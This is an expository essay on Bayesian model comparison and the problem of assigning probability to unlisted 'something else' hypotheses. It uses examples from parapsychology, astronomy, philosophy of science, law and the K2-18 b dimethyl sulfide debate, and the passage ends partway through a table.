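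If telepathy, chance, and error or fraud each have a prior of one third, the run of 17 cards raises the probability of telepathy to 91%. Someone else might list ten kinds of error and fraud separately, from a careless clerk to a hidden radio. If each kind has a likelihood of 0.1 and all twelve explanations have equal priors, the posterior probability of telepathy is only 50%. A believer can get back to 91% by listing ten kinds of telepathy, even though all three people have the same information.

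The solution is to choose a prior for the whole family of explanations first, then divide it among the members. If error and fraud together have a prior of one in a thousand, describing fifty kinds of them does not make them more probable. The same problem arises with statistical hypotheses about which effects in a study are exactly zero. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) describes a prior that gives equal probability to each possible number of such constraints, then divides that probability among the patterns with that number. With ten unrelated effects, the pattern in which none is zero gets a prior of 1/11, rather than the 1/1,024 it would get if all 1,024 patterns were equally probable. These priors depend on which constraints the researcher thought plausible, so the paper recommends reporting those constraints too.

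### Averaged likelihoods

In the card example, the likelihood of 0.1 for error or fraud is an average over the different kinds of error or fraud. Suppose there are ten equally probable kinds, and one of them (someone whispers the answers) would certainly produce a perfect run, while the other nine never would. The colleague could instead list whispering alone, with a prior of 10⁻⁴ and a likelihood of 1. The product of prior and likelihood is 10⁻⁴ either way.

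The colleague could think of ninety more mistakes that could not produce a perfect run, such as spilling tea on the score sheet, and share the same total prior equally among all hundred. The average likelihood would then fall to 0.01, and the probability of telepathy would rise from 1% to 9%. Adding versions that predict the result poorly lowers a hypothesis's average likelihood, even though whispering explains the cards as well as before. To avoid this, the colleague has to give each version a share of the prior that reflects how probable it is.

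Jaynes favored the telepathy hypothesis by giving it the success rate that best fit the scores. If every success rate from 20% to 100% were equally probable under telepathy, its average likelihood would be about 140 times lower. A factor of 140 is negligible next to 10¹³⁶, but it matters when comparing telepathy with deception, where the likelihoods are about equal. A fair comparison would also average over the success rates that a cheat might have chosen.

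The same averaging affects ordinary statistics. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, considers a study that tests whether some average is exactly zero. Under the rival hypothesis the average is not zero, and its prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If *n* is the number of measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the result lies *z* standard errors from zero, then:

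Bayes factor for zero = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

As τ grows, the exponential part approaches a constant while the square root keeps growing. A wide prior spreads most of its probability over large effects, which the data contradict, so the rival's average likelihood falls and the Bayes factor for zero rises. With 50 measurements and *z* = 2, that factor is 0.83 if τ is 0.8, and 1.47 if τ is 1.5. Two researchers who choose different values of τ can therefore disagree about which hypothesis the same data favour.

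Lovric calls this a paradox, but the disagreement in that example is small. Starting from even odds, one researcher gives zero a posterior of 45% and the other 60%, and both should conclude that they have learned little. The disagreement is more worrying in larger studies. With 5,000 measurements and *z* = 1.96, raising τ from 0.05 to 2 raises the Bayes factor from 0.62 to 20.7 and the posterior for zero from 38% to 95%. Both researchers have calculated correctly, but one tested zero against a small effect and the other against an effect that might be huge.

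*Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) warns astronomers who study planets around other stars that widening the prior for a quantity into regions the data rule out lowers the model's average likelihood roughly in proportion, even if the posterior for that quantity doesn't change. An astronomer who checks only that posterior won't notice the drop.

### Explanations that protect a belief

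A rival explanation can also rescue a hypothesis when one of its predictions fails. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated that an unknown planet could be pulling on it, and astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it.

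Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses these cases to ask when it is rational to blame an *auxiliary hypothesis*, one of the background assumptions that connect a theory to observations. Let *h* be the theory, *a* the auxiliary hypothesis and *d* the observation that contradicts the two together. A formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens gives:

P(h given d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

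Suppose an astronomer in 1845 was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 50% sure that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. The odd orbit should lower the astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory only to 82%, but confidence in "no unknown planet" to 9%. If the astronomer had been 95% sure that there was no such planet, confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen to 31%. So it can be rational to blame an auxiliary hypothesis, such as "no unknown planet", if the theory was well supported and the auxiliary hypothesis was doubtful before the anomaly appeared.

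The formula assumes that every other combination of theory and auxiliary hypothesis predicts the observation perfectly. Gershman argues that people tend to reason this way because they expect only a few explanations to be probable and expect those few to fit almost exactly. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something was blocking it. He doesn't claim to show that this reasoning is correct, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A hypothetical planet such as Vulcan could have disturbed Mercury's orbit by almost any amount, so the likelihood of that explanation is averaged over many possible planets that would have given the wrong figure. General relativity gave the right figure with nothing to adjust. If one in a hundred possible planets would have given the right figure, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of relativity.

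An excuse protects a belief much better when it covers every failure at once. Suppose a believer is 90% sure that a man is telepathic, and thinks there is a 10% chance that any given test will fail for some harmless reason, such as a headache. One failed test lowers the probability of telepathy to 47%, a second to 8% and a third to below 1%, because each failure needs a separate piece of bad luck. Suppose instead that the excuse is "his powers vanish when sceptics are present", also with a probability of 10%. The first failure in front of sceptics lowers the probability of telepathy to 47%, but further failures in front of them don't lower it any more. Soal used a similar defence in the 1950s when critics wanted him to vary his tests on two Welsh boys, arguing that changes tended to inhibit the effect.

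Sceptics have an all-purpose excuse too, because they can blame any success on fraud. But in Soal's case, unlike vanishing powers, fraud implied something further that could be checked, which was that the score sheets might show signs of tampering. Markwick found such signs. Astronomers tested the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses in a similar way, by looking for the planets through telescopes, and found only Neptune.

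Cosmologists' current dispute over dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is an example. In the standard model, dark energy's density never changes. Supernova data from the Dark Energy Survey, combined with a map of galaxies, appeared to favour a density that changes over time. George Efstathiou suggested that the data had slightly wrong brightnesses for nearby supernovae, which came from older surveys. The survey's team disputed this.

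*Dynamic or Systematic?* (Ormondroyd, Handley and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without a brightness error, which was equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 magnitudes. Standard cosmology with the error had the highest average likelihood, beating a flexible model of changing dark energy without it. An unnecessary error term would have lowered the model's average, but the chosen range still matters. If the data pin the error down to a small part of that range, a range ten times as wide would cut the average about tenfold. The survey's team has since recalibrated its supernovae, which weakened the case for changing dark energy but did not remove it.

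### Showing a range of priors and lists

The practical remedy is to repeat the calculation with different priors and lists of explanations, and publish all the answers. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) explains that it checks whether modest changes to a prior change the conclusion, and cites several sets of reporting guidelines that stress sensitivity analysis. For the 17 cards, the posterior for telepathy is as follows.

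| Prior for telepathy | Error and fraud omitted | Prior for error or fraud: 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9999% | 99.99% | 91% | 9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 91% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |

The columns that include error and fraud show that readers who disagree about telepathy should be arguing about how far to trust the laboratory. In the column without error and fraud, the prior for telepathy seems hardly to matter, since even Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion leads to a posterior of 99%.

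A researcher can also look for the worst case. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) does this for case studies in which researchers trace the causes of a single event. It uses the version of the rival hypothesis that makes the observations most probable, then calculates how much evidence remains against that version. In the card example, the worst version of fraud produces a perfect run every time, so its likelihood is 1 instead of 0.1, and the posterior probability of telepathy drops from 1% to 0.1%.

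*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compared several versions of the conversation with a baseline, using priors of three widths, each twice as wide as the last. For the version called Just-the-Facts, the Bayes factor for "no difference from the baseline" nearly doubled each time, from 4.56 to 9.11 to 17.70. For a version without facts, the Bayes factor for a difference fell from 38.5 to 9.33. These results are reassuring because the width of the prior greatly affected the strength of the evidence but never changed its direction.

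The range should include only priors that someone could defend, and a flat prior often isn't one of them. Gelman describes a survey in which 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents. After a correction for the number of comparisons, chance alone would give a difference at least as large about 20% of the time. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that attractive parents really have more daughters is 90%. But known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, change it by less than half a percentage point. A prior that takes this into account lowers the posterior to about 60%. Listing both figures in a table without comment would suggest that they are equally reasonable.

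*Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* recommends reporting priors, Bayes factors and posteriors together, so that readers can substitute their own priors. Readers can also add a rival that the researcher omitted if they can estimate its likelihood, but the right explanation will still be missing if nobody has thought of it.

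## Can "something else" be given a probability?

A researcher can allow for an explanation that nobody has thought of by adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses. This entry is the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. It makes the list complete, but Bayes' rule then requires a prior and a likelihood for it. Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether anyone can supply these numbers.

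### The 1962 exchange

The statistician George Barnard raised the problem in a 1962 discussion, reproduced in *G.A. Barnard*, a post on Deborah Mayo's blog. He pointed out that the probabilities of a list of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list covers every possibility, and he thought nobody could ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. He preferred to talk about likelihoods, which don't have to add up to 1.

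Leonard Savage replied that we can always complete the list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He thought that the prior of "something else" was usually very small, but conceded that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague. His example was the melting point of californium. Asking for it assumes that there is one, but californium might turn straight from solid to gas, or behave like glass. Savage said that a researcher can still use Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each possible melting point, assuming that californium has one. This calculation doesn't need a prior for "there is no melting point" or a likelihood for the thermometer reading in that case.

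Barnard objected that we do not know the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". A hypothesis has to be definite enough to give the data a probability, and "something else" is not.

Lindley called this a red herring. He said a posterior gives the probabilities of the suggested hypotheses on the condition that there is nothing new, and if somebody proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, we bring it in. The statistician Maurice Bartlett objected that this was inconsistent, because the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley denied that it was ever zero. All the other hypotheses might have a combined prior of ε, and his stated probabilities were conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. (How to take a new hypothesis out of ε is a separate problem.) Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of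 letter had "an emotional significance", since mathematicians use ε for tiny quantities. Lindley said he didn't care what it was as long as it was not 1.

Barnard then imagined testing two pennies, considering different alternatives for each, and finding a probability of one third that each is fair. He saw no reason to treat the two results alike. Lindley said a third means the same thing in both cases, and he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this makes sense only for someone who knows the condition is true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that this was possible but said it was not the aim. Likelihoods already give the odds between two listed hypotheses, and he thought probability could add only the odds of one hypothesis against "the rest of the universe".

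Egon Pearson, another statistician, drily suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer.

### One unknown likelihood

Lindley and Barnard were each right about a different kind of claim, as a small example shows. Suppose explanations A and B have priors of 60% and 30%, and the catch-all has the remaining 10%. The data have a likelihood of 0.02 under A, 0.01 under B and an unknown *x* under the catch-all. Then:

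P(A given the data) = 0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × *x*) = 0.012 / (0.015 + 0.1*x*)

| Likelihood under "something else" (*x*) | A | B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 87% |

A is four times as probable as B in every row, because *x* cancels when we divide one posterior by the other. Lindley can therefore say that A has a probability of 80% if the truth is A or B. But the probability that A is true depends on *x* and could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. We can't even say whether the data support A, because its probability rises from the initial 60% if *x* is below 0.05 and falls if *x* is above 0.05.

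In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher Wesley Salmon calls the catch-all's likelihood "totally intractable". The catch-all contains every future discovery, so estimating its likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. Some of the undiscovered hypotheses make the evidence certain, but the likelihood is an average over all of them, and we don't know that average. Salmon therefore recommends giving up absolute probabilities for theories and comparing theories in pairs, using the odds form of Bayes' rule, where the catch-all cancels out.

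Comparing only the theories on a list can overwhelmingly favour one that is false. In Salmon's example, Copernicus's system, in which the Earth orbits the Sun, predicts that Venus shows a wide range of phases, while Ptolemy's predicts that it always looks like nearly the same crescent. Galileo saw the full range through his telescope. If those two systems were the only ones compared, Copernicus's would now be certain. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a third, in which the other planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits a motionless Earth. It predicts the same phases of Venus, and it also explained why astronomers couldn't see the shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth would cause. Salmon thinks it was clearly the best available theory until Newton.

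In the nineteenth century, physicists were choosing between wave and particle theories of light. David Brewster had discovered that some gases block light of one precise colour but let through almost identical colours. In 1831 he argued that the wave theory could not explain this, but he had no explanation from the particle theory either. Salmon remarks that the catch-all, the hypothesis that something else is true, looked very strong at this point. The blocked colours, which appear as dark lines in the spectrum, later contributed to the overthrow of classical physics. A physicist in 1831 could have been right to prefer waves to particles but wrong to think that either theory was probably the whole truth.

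### When a tiny prior matters

Savage's answer to Barnard relies on the catch-all having a small prior. Lindley's result, that leaving out improbable hypotheses does little harm if they stay improbable, relies on this too. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) shows how much harm leaving them out can do when they don't stay improbable.

In their example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. If heads comes on the first flip, every ball is marked A except one marked Z. If it comes on the second flip, every ball is marked B except one marked Z, and so on through the alphabet. Every ball is marked Z only if heads first comes on the 26th flip. (After 26 tails, the flipping starts again.) The "A theory" has a prior of about 0.5, and the "Z theory" about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 67 million.

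Suppose you draw one ball and it is a Z. This is certain under the Z theory and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under each of the others, so the probability of the A theory falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper prints 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is an arithmetic error.) The last three theories, X, Y and Z, together had a prior of about one in ten million. If you had ignored them to save effort, you would still give the A theory a probability of 0.5, because the remaining theories all predict a Z equally badly.

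Their other example concerns the shape of the Earth. Suppose we are 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and give a prior of one in ten million to the possibility that it is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. If every astronaut had seen a tetrahedron and every photograph from space had shown one, the probability of a spherical Earth should fall to about 0.1%. Someone who had left out tetrahedrons as too silly to mention would still put it at about 99.999%. The paper doesn't state the likelihood of this evidence if the Earth is a sphere, but a likelihood of one in ten billion would give the 0.1%.

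Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore very improbable theories if at least one theory we keep makes the data reasonably probable, or if no theory we ignore does. We can check the first condition, but we usually can't check the second for theories nobody has thought of. No likelihood is more than 1, so the ignored theories add at most their total prior to the denominator of Bayes' rule. In the example with A and B, the listed theories give the data an average likelihood of about 0.017. If the catch-all's prior were 0.1% instead of 10%, the posterior of A would lie between 75% and 80% whatever *x* was. With a prior of 1%, it would lie between 50% and 80%.

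This check is too strict for detailed data. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so an unknown theory that predicted exactly that sequence would end up far more probable than "the coin is fair", even with a prior of 1%. But the catch-all's probabilities for the million or so possible sequences have to add up to 1, so its average likelihood is about one in a million, the same as the fair coin's. We should therefore suspect "something else" after twenty heads in a row, which many hidden causes would produce, but not after an ordinary jumble of heads and tails. This partly answers Barnard. Nobody knows the probability of the data given "something else", but we know it can't be high for every possible outcome.

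### How large should the catch-all's prior be?

Savage thought the catch-all usually deserved a very small prior, while Abner Shimony thought that in science it deserved a fairly large one. Shimony had argued in 1955 that zero priors lead people to accept bets they can lose but never win. In a 1970 essay called "Scientific Inference", he proposed *tempered personalism*. Personalists hold that a probability measures one person's confidence. Shimony limited the choice of priors with a rule, which he restates in *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller. The rule is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should have a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation.

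Shimony's rule is more demanding than Cromwell's rule. If telepathy is a serious proposal, the psychologist's prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ breaks Shimony's rule. According to Salmon, Shimony reasoned that scientists have succeeded often enough for serious proposals to deserve a real chance, but that science is also difficult and frustrating, so each proposal should start with a fairly low probability and the catch-all with a fairly high one. Shimony did not think it sensible to give the catch-all an exact number.

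Teller complained that Shimony had not explained what counts as "seriously proposed". Shimony had recognised that a precise definition would be arbitrary and a vague one would leave too much to personal judgement. He suggested that a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have led to good ideas in the past, and he preferred to apply this test broadly instead of admitting only proposals from people with the right credentials. Teller also objected that only the history of inquiry can show whether serious proposals are more likely than others to be near the truth. Shimony conceded that he had separated argument from experience too sharply. But he pointed out that drawing lessons from history already assumes that we can extrapolate from it, and said we lose nothing we want by trying to.

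More recent work shows that this advice is hard to turn into numbers. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does so for supersymmetry, the idea that each known particle has a heavier partner, here one within reach of experiments. Physicists know of no other explanation for several pieces of evidence that supersymmetry would explain, so the model includes a hypothesis that covers only explanations no one has thought of yet. By default, this hypothesis gets the same prior that the model gives to the viability of a new hypothesis with no support yet, while a more pessimistic scientist doubles it.

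Defining the catch-all as "something else that explains this evidence" makes Barnard's problem easier, since a good explanation has to make the evidence fairly probable. But this moves the uncertainty into the prior, because someone still has to judge how probable it was, before the evidence came in, that an unknown theory would predict it.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) agrees with Barnard. The model combines several views of what consciousness requires, weighted by their credibility, to judge whether systems such as AI models are conscious. Its developers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they knew neither its prior nor what it would predict. They expect the more general views in the model to cover many of the missing theories, but warn that the results reflect only current theories.

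Beyond heeding this warning, readers can try out values themselves. Suppose a model of this kind gives a system a 20% probability of being conscious, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the truth lies outside its theories. Under the missing theory, the system might be certainly conscious or certainly not, so the reader's probability should lie between 14% and 44%. This range is wide, but it excludes near-certainty in either direction.

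The right prior for "something else" also depends on the question. Chemists have measured many melting points, so it would have been odd to give "something else" a high prior when predicting californium's. Scientists have less reason to trust their lists of hypotheses when they study consciousness, or an object such as 'Oumuamua, the first known visitor from outside the solar system.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

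In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that the history of science gives us reason to assign the catch-all a substantial probability, at least for fundamental theories about remote parts of nature. Scientists often support such theories by eliminating the alternatives they can think of. Stanford studied cases, including nineteenth-century theories of heredity, in which scientists became confident this way although there were good alternatives they had never considered. We know the alternatives were good because other scientists later proposed them, took them seriously and even preferred them. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have unconceived alternatives that are at least as plausible on our present evidence. He concludes that we should trust the observable predictions of these theories without believing that the theories are true,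 a position known as *instrumentalism*.

Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unconceived theory as plausible as our best one, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as our best theory. Suppose each has a probability of 30%, and two other known theories have 20% each. If experiments rule out those two, the best theory and the catch-all each rise to 50%. Experiments can't easily lower the catch-all's probability, because we have reason to think it contains a theory that fits the evidence as well as the best one does. So eliminating rivals can never raise the best theory's probability much above one half.

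Two such unconceived theories would lower the ceiling to one third. But someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that an equally plausible rival exists could reach about 75%, the average of 50% and 100%. The ceiling therefore depends on how strongly Stanford's inference from history supports the existence of such rivals.

Ruhmkorff has several objections to that inference. He thinks the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing existing alternatives, not that there are any now. Better evidence may also come later. If a theory survives for centuries while well-funded scientists try hard to replace it, that will be a good reason to think that no plausible alternative exists, though the people who believe the theory today will not live to see that evidence.

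Ruhmkorff also doubts that anyone can tell which theories Stanford's argument threatens. Stanford means it to apply only where we have good reason to doubt that we can exhaust the alternatives, but his own cases show that scientists are bad at judging this. Past failures are not a clear guide either. Nineteenth-century biologists failed to think of good alternatives about heredity, but modern genetics is so different from their theories that it is hard to say whether their failure counts more against genetics than against chemistry. Ruhmkorff thinks looking for features of research associated with past errors would be more promising, as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis did in medicine when he linked errors to small samples and selective publication.

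Even a logically complete list of hypotheses can omit the specific answer that matters. Ruhmkorff's example is human origins. The options that people evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all cover every possibility. But genetic data changed the question to how much early modern humans interbred with various archaic populations, and the four options are too general to compare.

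Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that scientists may give the catch-all a range of probabilities, some optimistic and some pessimistic. One of his reasons is that many scientists would work less well if they thought their theories were probably false. This is a good reason for a laboratory to employ some optimists. But it gives someone deciding whether to rely on a theory little reason to share their confidence, because a researcher's motivation has no bearing on how likely the theory is to be true.

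### Searching and finding nothing

Stanford argues that past failures to think of alternatives are evidence against present theories. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) asks when a failure to find an alternative can count in a theory's favour. Physicists have often reasoned this way. From the 1980s they were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, partly because they knew of no other way to account for the data. Supporters of string theory, which present experiments are far from being able to test, make a similar argument.

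The search can tell us something about the theory only indirectly, through the number of alternatives that exist. Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations, on these assumptions:

- If we already knew how many alternatives there were, learning that scientists had not found one would tell us nothing more about the theory.
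- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard they are to find, which includes how clever and well equipped the scientists are.
- A failed search doesn't become more likely if there are more alternatives, or less likely if the problem is harder.
- Having more alternatives doesn't make it more probable that the theory is right.
- We are unsure how many alternatives there are, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both a failed search and the theory more probable.

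A made-up example shows how this works and how weak the result can be. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or nine, with a probability of 50% each. If it has none, it is right, and if it has nine, it has a one in ten chance of being right, so its overall probability is 55%. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, scientists will fail to find any of them 20% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. If they search for years and find nothing, the probability that the theory is right rises to 68%, but the probability that the problem is hard also rises, from 50% to 61%. If everyone had known from the start that the problem was hard, the theory's probability would have risen only to 57%.

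Dawid and colleagues accept that a failed search for alternatives may support the claim that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory. They also point out that their result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this person isn't certain of it. But the result depends on what counts as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues treat two theories as the same if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the mass of a particle. Physicists who trusted the Higgs mechanism did not have much confidence in any particular version of it.

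To decide how many alternatives to expect, they suggest looking at similar theories in the same research programme. If those theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, since scientists choosing among many rivals would often have picked the wrong one. This is a reasonable starting point, but Newton's theory of gravity also had an excellent record, and even led astronomers to Neptune, when there was still an alternative, general relativity, that nobody had conceived. Correct predictions are good evidence that few rivals disagree with a theory about the kinds of observation already made. They are weaker evidence about energies or distances that no experiment has reached, where string theory most needs support.

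### Reasonable doubt

Jurors face the same problem when a defence lawyer argues that something else must have happened but offers no alternative story. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, asks when this should lead to an acquittal. On a Bayesian view of criminal trials, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above some threshold, and legal scholars have suggested 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The denominator of Bayes' rule includes the catch-all, so the probability of guilt can't pass such a threshold unless the catch-all's posterior is low.

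Jellema doesn't think courts can include the catch-all in the calculation. Suppose the police never interviewed an important witness. We might guess that the testimony would have helped the defence, but not by how much. An overlooked scenario is even harder to assess, since we don't know what it is.

Many legal scholars think jurors should compare explanations instead of probabilities, but "something else" does badly in that comparison too. Jellema borrows an example from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in which you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary explains all this, while "it wasn't a burglary" explains nothing. If we judged hypotheses only by how well they explain the mess, "something else" would lose even to the story that aliens broke the lock and knocked over the furniture while dancing.

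Jellema's solution is to ask separately, before accepting the result of either method, whether we have good reason to believe that we have overlooked a plausible scenario in which the defendant is innocent. If so, there is reasonable doubt. Evidence of an overlooked scenario might be that the police investigated only one suspect, or that the prosecution's and defence's stories both contain impossible jumps in time. Jellema lists four things to consider: how good the investigation was, how well the known scenarios explain the facts, how good the evidence is, and how difficult the case is.

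The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya proposed looking only at whether the investigators behaved responsibly, for example by being open-minded and persistent. Jellema answers with two imaginary detectives. One is lazy and biased, but arrives at a jewellery shop to find that the staff have already caught the robber, who confesses and appears on the camera footage. The other is clever and hard-working, but has a murder case full of conflicting witnesses and can't see how the facts fit together. The lazy detective is right to think there is no plausible alternative, and the hard-working one is right to suspect there is, so the quality of the investigation can't be the only thing that matters.

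This test is sensible, but it comes closer to giving the catch-all a probability than Jellema suggests. Suppose guilt would be 99% probable if the truth were among the scenarios presented in court, and the threshold for conviction is 95%. If the defendant is innocent in every overlooked scenario, the court can convict only if those scenarios have a total posterior of no more than about 4%. Jurors who decide that a plausible alternative is too unlikely to worry about have in effect judged that the total is below this limit. They don't have to say whether it is 1% or 0.01%, or describe the overlooked scenarios. In the jewellery case, there is a good reason to put the total well below 4%, because an innocent explanation would have to account for the confession, the witnesses and the footage, but there is no such reason in the murder case.

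## How much did the list of rivals matter in claims of extraterrestrial life?

Claims to have found signs of life beyond Earth usually begin with an observation that ordinary explanations don't seem to fit. The strength of such a claim depends on which ordinary explanations the scientists considered and how many others there might be. In recent years astronomers have disagreed about the possible explanations for a gas on a distant planet and for an oddly shaped object that passed through the solar system.

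### Inferring a gas by comparing models

K2-18 b is a planet about 124 light-years away, with roughly 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius. It gets about as much light from its small red star as Earth gets from the Sun. Every 33 days it passes in front of the star and blocks about 0.3% of the starlight. The planet looks slightly larger at the wavelengths that gases in its atmosphere absorb most. Astronomers measure its apparent size at each wavelength and try to work out which gases would produce that pattern.

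Many gases absorb light at similar wavelengths, so astronomers compare models of the whole atmosphere. One model might contain methane and carbon dioxide, and another might add a third gas. The Bayes factor for the third gas is the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, each averaged over the abundances, temperatures and clouds that the model allows.

Astronomers often convert this Bayes factor into standard deviations ("sigma"), which can make it look stronger than it is. In most sciences, noise alone would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries, but in this field 3 sigma usually means a Bayes factor of about 20. Someone who initially gave the gas a 50% chance of being present should therefore still allow a 5% chance that it is absent, and even that figure assumes one of the two models is right.

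Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, explain that the inventors of this method wanted to start with a model covering every reasonable possibility and remove one gas at a time. Nobody can do this in full, because databases hold absorption data for hundreds of gases, and just ten gases give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs of models to compare. Astronomers choose a shorter list, so the sigmas measure how well a gas does against that list.

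An earlier mistake about K2-18 b shows the danger of leaving out a rival explanation. The Hubble Space Telescope recorded strong absorption at about 1.4 micrometres, and four analyses attributed it to water vapour at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. One of them left methane out of its models. Methane absorbs at nearly the same wavelength, and a later study found that it could also explain the data. In 2023, James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observations over a wider range of wavelengths gave 4 to 5 sigma evidence for methane and no strong evidence for water.

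### The claim of dimethyl sulfide

The JWST data from 2023, taken in near-infrared light, also contained a weak hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS). On Earth this gas comes overwhelmingly from living things, especially marine plankton. The Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues observed the planet again at longer, mid-infrared wavelengths. In 2025 they reported evidence at about 3 sigma for DMS, the related gas dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both.

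The researchers began with a model of 20 gases, in which only DMDS stood out. When they removed it, DMS stood out, and with both removed, no gas did. They then cut the list to methane, carbon dioxide, DMS and DMDS, and compared this model with one containing only methane and carbon dioxide. The data favored the four-gas model at 2.9 to 3.4 sigma.

There were reasons to cut the list. The data came from a single pass in front of the star and were too noisy to constrain 20 gases at once, and the four-gas model had a higher average likelihood than the 20-gas one. But in the final comparison, DMS and DMDS were the only possible explanations, apart from noise, for anything that methane and carbon dioxide could not explain.

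### Ninety other gases

Welbanks and colleagues repeated the comparison and also got 3.0 sigma for DMS and DMDS. They then replaced the two sulfur gases with a single hydrocarbon, a molecule made only of hydrogen and carbon, and tried 90 hydrocarbons in turn. These are reasonable candidates because starlight turns methane into other hydrocarbons, as happens on Titan and Neptune.

Each of the 90 molecules raised the average likelihood, 59 of them by more than 2 sigma. Propyne did best, at 3.1 sigma, higher than DMS and DMDS together. Astronomers have found propyne on Titan and on all four giant planets of the solar system. Welbanks and colleagues don't claim to have found it on K2-18 b, since its 3.1 sigma has the same weakness as the original 3 sigma.

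Another test started with a model of 21 gases, including DMS and DMDS, and removed them one at a time. Only five removals made a difference of 1.2 sigma or more, and none reached 2 sigma. When a model includes many gases with overlapping spectra, the remaining gases can compensate for the one removed. The test therefore shows that the data can be explained without DMS, but not that DMS is absent.

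It is also unclear whether explaining the mid-infrared data requires any gas. Welbanks and colleagues tested a flat line, meaning a planet that looks equally large at every wavelength, against the two processed versions of the data that Madhusudhan's group had published. If the flat line were correct, random noise would produce at least as much scatter as observed 38% of the time for one version and 26% for the other.

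### A search through 661 molecules

Madhusudhan's group replied with a much longer list. In *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18 b* (2025), Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues added 661 molecules, one at a time, to the model with methane and carbon dioxide. Ten of them, including DMS and propyne, had a Bayes factor of at least 7.4 in both versions of the mid-infrared data. The group checked the leading candidates with two other computer programs, then tested those that remained on the near-infrared data. Only DMS passed every stage, and its near-infrared result depended on how the group allowed for offsets between JWST's detectors.

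Astronomers usually require a Bayes factor of about 12 for "moderate" evidence, but the group lowered this to 7.4 because different programs give somewhat different answers. DMS scored between 7 and 16 in the six mid-infrared tests. With the usual threshold, only chloroethane, an industrial chemical, would have passed all six.

Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not correct for testing so many molecules. We can see how much this matters from the Bayes factors that one of their programs gave for one version of the mid-infrared data. Suppose "no extra gas" has a prior probability of one half and the extra gases on the list share the other half equally. For the longest list, suppose also that the 651 molecules outside the top ten have an average Bayes factor of 1.

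| Extra gases on the list | DMS | Propyne | No extra gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMS only | 90% | – | 10% |
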